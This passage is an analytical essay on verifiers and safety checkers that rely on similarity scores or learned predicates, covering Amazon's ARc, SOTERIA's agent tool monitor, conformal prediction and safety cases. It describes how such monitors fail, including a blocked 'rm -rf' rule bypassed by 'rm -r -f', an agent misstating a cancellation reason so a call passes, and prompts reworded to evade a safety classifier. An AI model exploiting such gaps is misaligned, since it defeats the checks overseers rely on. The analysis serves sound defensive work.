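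PL-Guard's own definition of a safe answer has the second form:

`safe_response :- \+ unsafe_compliance, \+ over_refusal.`

With the four probabilities from the privacy case, the simplest of its policies would give the answer a probability of about 0.75 of being safe, although the benchmark counts it as unsafe. The policy would also count any harm it has no predicate for as safe. The system uses this definition only for diagnosis, but its decisions follow the same logic because it keeps a draft whenever it finds nothing wrong.

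### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) require a proof before approving anything. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes ARc as a service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies, such as an airline's refund rules.

Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations agree, and by default all three must. It then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. The verdict is "Valid" only if both checks pass. Contradictory premises would imply any conclusion, so the system looks for contradictions before testing the conclusion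 and reports them as "Impossible".

The paper's example shows what exact rules can add. A senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Two Claude models from 2025 judged this answer valid. The solver found that the visitor could get in by buying $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total, with tax, to $35.34.

Softness enters through the translations and through the merging of variables. ARc translates a long policy piece by piece, so different pieces may use different variables for the same thing. It groups variables whose embeddings have high cosine similarity and replaces each group with one variable. If one page of an access policy produced `isShared` and another `isPublic`, and ARc grouped them, every later proof would treat them as identical. This soft match happens once, while the system is being built, and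 the proofs that depend on it include no score for it. Someone who reviews the rules may notice the merge, but it can't be detected from the proofs alone.

The measured soundness of ARc is 99.4%, but the word has a special meaning here:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The test had 563 question-and-answer pairs, each run three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Ten were wrong approvals. An and colleagues recognize that a checker that never approved anything would make no wrong approvals, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the system approves, which was 14.9%.

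| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness as defined | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, which is a reasonable concern for a company that runs a chatbot. Someone checking a particular approval needs the last column, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals, but it also roughly halved the number of approvals, which alone would be expected to remove 13. LINC looks better still, but it could not translate the text in 696 cases.

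The soundness figure also depends on the share of test answers that are valid. A third of the answers were not valid, and ARc approved 1.8% of those. If none of the answers had been valid, the same error rate would have given a soundness of 98.2%.

These results came from policies nobody had corrected. In a small case study on one airline's refund policy, several hours of human review removed both wrong approvals and raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5%. The reviewed version approved only 20 answers, all correctly, and the reviewers saw some of the test cases while they worked.

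ARc also held up fairly well when a language model kept revising rejected answers, which is when a soft checker is most likely to fail. The test included 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. Three language-model judges in agreement had approved answers to 9, and three other methods had each approved answers to all 14.

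### Checking a report by similarity

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) comes closest to the soft matching of the earlier provers. It presents HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. A language model drafts each chapter from the expert's notes, and a checker compares the draft with the notes.

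Dates, serial numbers and other structured details must match exactly after the system converts dates to a common format. For ordinary sentences, the checker combines five measures of similarity, some based on shared words and some on embeddings. By default, a sentence in the draft counts as supported if its combined score with a sentence in the notes is above 45% and the five measures agree well enough. This relies on the assumption that the draft sentence is true if the similar sentence in the notes is true.

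| What the system checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs, before drafting | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

More than a quarter of the invented statements therefore passed. Sigloch and Benzmüller explain that a plausible invention can be worded almost like a true statement. Negations and opposites exposed the same weakness in embeddings. The second row also shows that exact comparison alone does not guarantee exact results, because the checker can compare a serial number only after a text pattern has identified it as one.

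The checker passes a statement only if it finds a match, so a false match can let an invented statement through. A higher threshold would catch more inventions but also flag more true paraphrases. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test the range of thresholds systematically or report a rate of false alarms, so it is unknown how many more true paraphrases a stricter setting would flag. The expert still reviews and signs every report. In a trial with six reports, review took twice as long with the system, but total working time fell by 30%.

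### Specifications that contain a neural network

A learned predicate can also appear inside the property that a verifier proves. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that a network driving a car brakes whenever a stop sign is in view. Nobody can define "stop sign" in terms of pixels, so they use a second network, called a specification network, to recognize one:

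if g(image) = yes, then f(image) = decelerate

Here f drives the car and g recognizes stop signs. The verifier turns each artificial neuron in both networks into an equation and asks a solver for an image that g recognizes as a stop sign but for which f does not brake. If no such image exists, the property holds for every possible image, including those that nobody has tested. (The printed theorem says "satisfiable" where it needs "unsatisfiable".)

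The proof step is exact, but it only guarantees a property of the two networks. That guarantee extends to actual stop signs only if g recognizes every stop sign. If neither network recognizes a sign covered in stickers, the property still holds, but the car doesn't stop. A network g that always answered "no" would make the property true for any f. The danger is therefore that g misses signs, while its false detections only produce misleading counterexamples. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes.

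Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that f assigns an image to a class whenever g does. On handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every test but one, which ran out of time. On traffic signs, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network. They suspect that the low resolution explains the difference. They do not report how accurate the specification networks were, so it is unclear how many real signs the proofs cover.

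The method still lets users state properties that had no formal version before. In another experiment, a specification network limited the search to images that resembled the training data. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas the ordinary verifier had mostly returned random noise.

### Does Soteria have a learned part in its core?

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which tools a language-model agent may use. The agent writes a plan, the program verifier Dafny checks it against formal rules, and a monitor then checks each tool call before it happens. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer has not flown any part of it. The monitor searches the list of past calls and compares names, values and order. It uses no embeddings, language model or threshold, so the part that enforces the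 rules contains nothing learned.

The learned parts surround this core. A language model drafts the formal rules from the written policy, and people check them by hand. Plans may include steps that leave a decision to the model, such as choosing flights. The system checks that the result meets a stated condition, for example, that the chosen flights have enough seats, but it does not check whether the customer would want those flights.

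Grounding also happens, less visibly, when the agent fills in a tool's inputs. In the online shop used for testing, the agent may cancel an order only if the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The monitor checks for an exact match, but the agent writes the reason after talking to the customer. If the customer says "I found it cheaper elsewhere" and the agent enters "no longer needed", the call passes.

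Across 207 tasks and four language models, Soteria had no rule violations, while no other method obeyed the rules in more than 93% of tasks in any test. Soteria's monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, so the design should produce no violations. The result is better evidence that the monitor works than that the rules are correct and complete, since He and colleagues had to correct some rules and add others while auditing the results.

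The published list still contains at least one gap. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formal rule, as printed, accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking either rule. This is an ordinary false premise that anyone can find by reading the two formulas, whereas an error behind a similarity score of 0.80 can't be found by reading the score.

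Another rule shows how exact matching fails when a checker blocks only what it recognizes. The rule forbids terminal commands that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, or any of three similar strings. The command `rm -r -f` followed by an ordinary folder name does the same thing but contains none of the four strings, so the rule allows it.

### How many rules need a learned predicate?

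Safety checkers may need learned predicates for fewer rules than current practice suggests. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in three test collections for agents in specific settings, including customer service and medical records. Exact checks could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Exact checks removed a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed, possibly because a blocked agent learns what went wrong and can try again.

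All three collections came with precise written rules, which is unusual. Of the 80 collections that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no safety or security requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. An exact check can't test for such a goal until someone defines its terms.

If the file store has a setting for who can open each file, the access checker can look up whether a file is `public` without using a model. But to apply a rule against reading files that contain medical details, someone or something has to read each file and decide whether it contains them.

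## Which guarantees can be recovered, and what do they cost?

Designers of a checker with learned matches can recover some assurance by checking each finished proof exactly, approving the matching assumptions in advance, measuring the error rate on labelled cases, or proving that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of its inputs. These methods provide very different guarantees. An exact check gives assurance about a single decision, such as the one about job7, whereas a measured error rate describes many decisions without identifying which are wrong.

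### Searching softly and checking exactly

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a neural solver's output should always have to pass a sound symbolic check when people can state the constraints exactly, checking takes little computation, and violations have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. SATNet, a network that learned the rules from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on. It solved only 3.2% of harder puzzles, which started with 17 to 34 digits filled in instead of 31 to 42. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles. In the design that Kong and colleagues recommend, a network proposes a solution, a checker tests it in under a microsecond, and an ordinary solver takes over if the test fails. With AKOrN as the proposer, the checker would reject every wrong solution,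 and the solver would handle about one in ten of the harder puzzles.

One of the four objections they answer is that larger networks will eventually learn the constraints. Part of their reply is that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their better argument is that even a network that is right 99.9% of the time doesn't show which of its answers are wrong, while an exact check can identify them with almost no computation.

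Another objection is that a language model can call a solver by itself. Kong and colleagues reply that the model may skip the call, state the problem wrongly or ignore the result, so every output has to pass the check before it reaches the user. They answer the complaint that real constraints are messy by saying that those with an exact form can still be enforced.

The last objection, that a good enough learned judge could make the final check, matters most for soft provers. Kong and colleagues answer that any judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers turns the guarantee into a statistical one. This seems right, and it applies to a similarity threshold as much as to a language model. But one of the successes they cite doesn't meet this standard. The system raised GPT-4's score on a coding benchmark from 80% to 91% by running tests that the model had written itself, and a wrong program can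 pass such tests.

Mathematicians who receive AI-written proofs use an exact check of this kind. Lean's reference manual advises them to write a "challenge" file in a trusted environment that states each theorem and has a placeholder for its proof. A tool called comparator then examines the submitted proof. According to Lean's package site, a proof that passes is guaranteed to prove the same statement as the challenge, to use only the permitted axioms, and to be accepted by the kernel, the part of Lean that checks every step.

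The guarantee still assumes that the kernel works. On 28 July 2026, the release notes for Lean (2026) reported a bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even when the user ran comparator. The discussion page *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and traced the bug to the implementation, not to Lean's logic. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the same false disproof because of a different one. Errors like these are serious, but each repair protects every later proof, whereas correcting the score of one pair of predicates does not correct the score of any other pair.

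Exact checking is less useful for the access checker than for mathematics. It correctly refuses job7, but it would also refuse a job that opens a file shared with the whole company. Soft search can help find an exact proof faster, but it can't add conclusions. To reach more conclusions, the checker needs more premises.

### Approving the matching assumptions

The matching assumptions are the obvious source of new premises. A person reads an assumption such as `public(F) :- shared(F)` and approves it as a rule or rejects it. With the approved rules added as premises, the proof is exact and no longer depends on the similarity score. The score can still be used to show the reviewer the most likely candidates first.

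A reviewer can also repair an assumption. Suppose the file store records who can see each shared file. The reviewer could then replace the false rule with a true one:

`public(F) :- shared(F), audience(F,everyone).`

This rule lets jobs read files shared with the whole company and keeps job7 out of f3. No similarity threshold could separate the two.

The amount of review needed depends on the size of the vocabulary. A checker with 40 predicates has 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible assumptions, counting each direction separately, and most of them are easy to dismiss. With 10,000 group names there are almost 100 million, so reviewers could check only the matches that occur in proofs. Approvals also go out of date. A rule that was true when the company's only option was "share with everyone" becomes false once it introduces sharing with a single team.

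Reviewers who want a second check can run a solver on the old and new rules, but matching verdicts are weak evidence that the rules are equivalent. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing translations of written problems into logic with reference versions. A translation and its reference are equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false, which the solver Z3 can test. But a translation can reverse a "greater than" sign and still produce the same overall verdict as the reference. In the access checker, the false rule and the repaired one differ only on files like f3, and agree on every file that is shared with everyone or not shared at all.

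Singh and colleagues prove that if each correct translation has a wrong partner with the same verdict, a score based only on the verdict can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Repeating the same verdict test wouldn't help. The result follows almost directly from how they choose the pairs, so it doesn't show that such pairs are common.

They also trained a language model to judge translations without seeing the reference. On 950 translations, 260 of them wrong despite a matching verdict, it scored 0.961 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On logic problems in unfamiliar styles, its scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.964. They then asked a panel of language models which of a set of disputed translations captured the meaning of the original text. The trained judge scored 0.679 at predicting the panel's majority view, while an ordinary language-model judge scored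 0.778. So a model that is good at detecting departures from a reference may be worse at detecting departures from what people meant.

Using such a model to choose which assumptions a person should read first could save a lot of time. If the model approves assumptions without human review, the checker again depends on a learned score and a threshold.

### What a clean sample establishes

Where nobody can review every assumption, auditors can measure how often the checker is wrong by reviewing a random sample of its approvals. If 1% of all approvals were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. If auditors find no errors in a sample of 299, they can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong. If they plan to allow one error, they need a sample of 473 to make the same claim.

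Long proofs require a larger audit if the auditors sample single matches. By the union bound, a proof with ten soft matches has an error less than 1% of the time if each match is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. To show that per-match rate with 95% confidence, auditors need to check about 2,995 matches and find no errors, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05.

An audit that samples whole proofs needs only 299 of them, but checking all ten matches in each takes 2,990 separate judgments, so it saves less work than the sample size suggests. It saves more if the auditors can judge each conclusion directly, for example by asking f3's owner whether job7 should have access.

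Either way, the result is an average. Suppose one approval in 100 relies on matching `shared` with `public`, and a fifth of those approvals are wrong. These errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the checker made no other mistakes, 299 random approvals would all be right 55% of the time, and the claim of "under 1%" would be true, even though the checker would be wrong about one in five requests like job7's.

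Making a separate claim for each kind of match requires checking far more cases. To be 95% confident that every one of ten kinds is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, the auditors would need to check about 5,300 cases of each kind, or 53,000 in all, and find no errors.

The designers also have to measure the threshold's error rate on a different sample from the one they used to choose it. If they try many thresholds on the same cases and keep one that happens to show no errors, the calculation no longer holds.

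### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods whose guarantees account for how the threshold is chosen. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) describes the common version, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses, provided that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

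A simple version for the access checker uses 99 past requests that it should refuse. The designers set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the checker approves only requests that score above it. If a new unjustified request is exchangeable with the 99, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it comes first and passes with probability 1/100.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. If unjustified requests often score highly, the threshold rises and the checker refuses more justified requests.

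The 1% is an average over all the samples that the designers might have drawn. The threshold they actually got may be too low, and the chance that it lets through more than 1% of unjustified requests is 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 37%. With 299 unjustified requests in place of 99, that chance falls to 5%, which is the earlier calculation again. (The 1% here is a share of unjustified requests, whereas the audit measured a share of approvals.)

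The 1% limit is also only an average across groups, so one department's requests could wrongly pass far more often than that if other departments' requests did so less often. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for each input without some assumption about how the data are distributed.

### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails when the checker moves to a new department or people start to word their requests differently. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one dataset and tested them on another. The guarantee failed, and the theory provides no certified warning when this happens. However, the set of possible answers was empty for at least 96% of inputs in each of the 12 tests, and empty sets should be rare while the guarantee holds. A checker's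 operators could watch for empty sets without labelling any data.

Some methods try to correct for a change in the inputs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new inputs, which works only if there are enough new inputs to estimate how they differ from the labelled cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tested a safety monitor trained on ordinary prompts. The underlying classifier correctly classified 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The paper's method still kept its coverage above the promised level, but at a higher cost.

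An attacker can also defeat the reweighting. The attack in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* exploits a model's tendency to go along with others' opinions, so it changes the model's answer without changing the question. A method that compares old questions with new ones therefore detects no difference and makes no correction.

Rewording a request until it passes also breaks exchangeability. The successful wording was selected because it scored highly, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Counting all the attempts as one case would help if the labelled sample includes people who reword their requests just as persistently.

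### Guarantees that depend on who supplies the labels

Database researchers already offer this kind of guarantee for matches based on meaning. A semantic join pairs rows from two tables that satisfy a condition in plain language, such as "these two records describe the same company". Asking a language model about every pair is slow and expensive, while comparing embeddings is cheaper but less accurate. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (2025) lets the user set targets for precision, the share of returned pairs that are right, and recall, the share of right pairs that are returned. The user also sets a permitted probability of missing the targets, and the algorithm tries to meet them at the lowest cost.

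Here, "right" means that the language model accepted the match. *Accelerating Approximate Analytical Join Queries over Unstructured Data with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) likewise assumes that its expensive method gives the true answer. *Uber-Join* (2026) found that 96% to 99% of the pairs its language model accepted were correct, depending on the dataset. True precision fell below the target only when the user asked for 95% or more. That error rate is tolerable for merging customer lists, but an access checker that needs fewer than 1% wrong approvals can't get its labels from a model whose approvals are wrong up to 4% of the time.

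*SemReuse* (2026) comes even closer to soft matching, because it reuses the stored results of one query to answer another. This is safe if one condition implies the other, but the language model's answers sometimes violate the implication. For example, it might label a file as public but not as shared. The system therefore audits its own results, and none of its 476 certificates failed. The audits removed most of the savings, lowering the cost reduction from a factor of 1.97 to 1.06. Without them, though, the system found only 69% of the rows it should have returned.

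The same work compared language models as judges. Any two models gave the same label to 92% to 97% of the rows, mostly because both rejected them. Of the rows that at least one model accepted, both accepted only 49% to 70%. A certificate based on one model's labels gives little assurance about what another model, or a person, would accept.

### Certifying a region of embedding space

To ground a predicate, an encoder often turns a sentence into a vector, which a small network then classifies. A verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer for every vector in a box around a known example, so even an opponent can't find a vector in the box that changes the answer. But the proof doesn't show which sentences the encoder maps into the box.

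Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, examined this problem with two networks, one that had to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one that had to recognise medical questions. The researchers drew boxes around the vectors of training sentences, then made thousands of new versions of those sentences by adding typing errors, dropping or reordering words, and making similar changes. The last column below counts the new versions that landed in any box, verified or not.

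| Boxes | Task | Boxes verified | New versions inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes | Machine or human | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Tiny cubes | Medical | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes ten times as wide | Machine or human | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Cubes ten times as wide | Medical | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted to reworded sentences | Machine or human | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Boxes fitted to reworded sentences | Medical | 50.09% | 28.74% |

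In the medical task, the tiny cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new versions, despite their excellent results in the third column. The vectors have 30 dimensions, so a cube ten times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume, and the network usually changes its answer somewhere inside it.

Fitting each box to reworded versions of one sentence gave a better balance. Special training and a more precise verifier then raised the share of verified boxes to 45% for the first task and 82% for the second. In a later experiment that counted only verified boxes, the boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the new versions, almost the same as the shares of boxes verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. This suggests the test sentences were very similar to those used to fit the boxes, so coverage of what real users write may well be lower.

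A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, a language model asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human produced a question about enjoying conversation. If both questions' vectors lie in the same verified box, the proof guarantees that the network wrongly classifies them the same way. Casadio and colleagues found few such cases, though nobody had written the sentences deliberately to fall inside a box. For the machine-or-human task, the best-trained network had 3 verified boxes out of 3,400 that contained sentences from the wrong class, and for the medical task it had none.

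In the access checker, "visible to everyone in the company" and "visible to everyone in the data team" could easily fall in the same box. If the verified answer for that box is "public", the certificate guarantees the error that gives job7 access. If the answer is "not public", the error only causes needless refusals. Designers should therefore certify regions where the checker refuses.

### Reporting the result in a safety argument

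Someone has to decide whether the checker is good enough to use. In industries such as rail and offshore oil, operators support such decisions with a safety case, a written argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. In such an argument, the proof score could easily be mistaken for the degree of confidence in the conclusion.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested 12 methods that calculate confidence in this way. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine methods, they found a case that gave an implausible result. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable.

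One of Graydon and Holloway's cases has 21 hazards. When the evidence about a single hazard changed from good to very bad, the calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. When they described 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, it fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. In another case, when an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. They published a shorter version in 2017 and concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

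Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these results come from applying numbers to bad arguments. In their approach, reviewers look for objections and decide whether every step is logically sound before they calculate confidence. If nobody believed an argument's hazard list, the argument would fail before the calculation. For the acceptable versions, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence that the hazards have been removed by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in removal is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

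Bloomfield and Rushby's reply works against the examples, but they agree that their own formulas can hide one weak claim among many, and they rely on the earlier review to catch it. They dismiss the example of merging hazards as contrived, which is less convincing, since people who write safety cases have to divide up hazards somehow. Graydon and Holloway had also asked for evidence that different analysts reach similar results and that low confidence goes with more accidents, and answering counterexamples does not provide that evidence.

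*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has already adopted the approach for AI, partly because of this dispute. It also mentions interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom spoke well of quantitative methods. Effort is another obstacle. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how effort grows with the size of the argument. Of the three methods they compared, the one with the most complex decisions in the worst case needed the least effort on average.

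For soft proofs, the order that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend seems right whatever one thinks of their formulas. A reviewer who reads "every shared file is public" will reject it, and then 0.80 never enters the calculation. The safety argument can report the remaining evidence in its own terms:

| Evidence | What the argument can claim | What needs separate support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
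| Exact check | This approval follows from the listed rules and records | The rules and records are true, and the proof checker works | Refusals wherever no exact proof exists |
| Reviewed assumptions | A named reviewer judged each added rule true on a given date | The reviewer was right, and usage has not changed since | Expert time, again after each change |
| 299 clean approvals | Fewer than 1% of such approvals are wrong, with 95% confidence | The labels are right, and new requests resemble the sample | Labels, again whenever requests change |
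| Verified region | The classifier gives one answer throughout the region | Sentences in the region have the same meaning | Computation, and few sentences covered |

The 95% in the third row also needs care because the evidence may be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that includes this risk. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong, and knows nothing about the error rate if that belief is false. In the worst case, the chance that an approval is wrong is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%. If an exact rule kept the error rate below 10% even when the sample was misleading, the worst-case chance would be 1.45%. Collecting more clean cases would also lower it, but only while new requests resembled the old ones.
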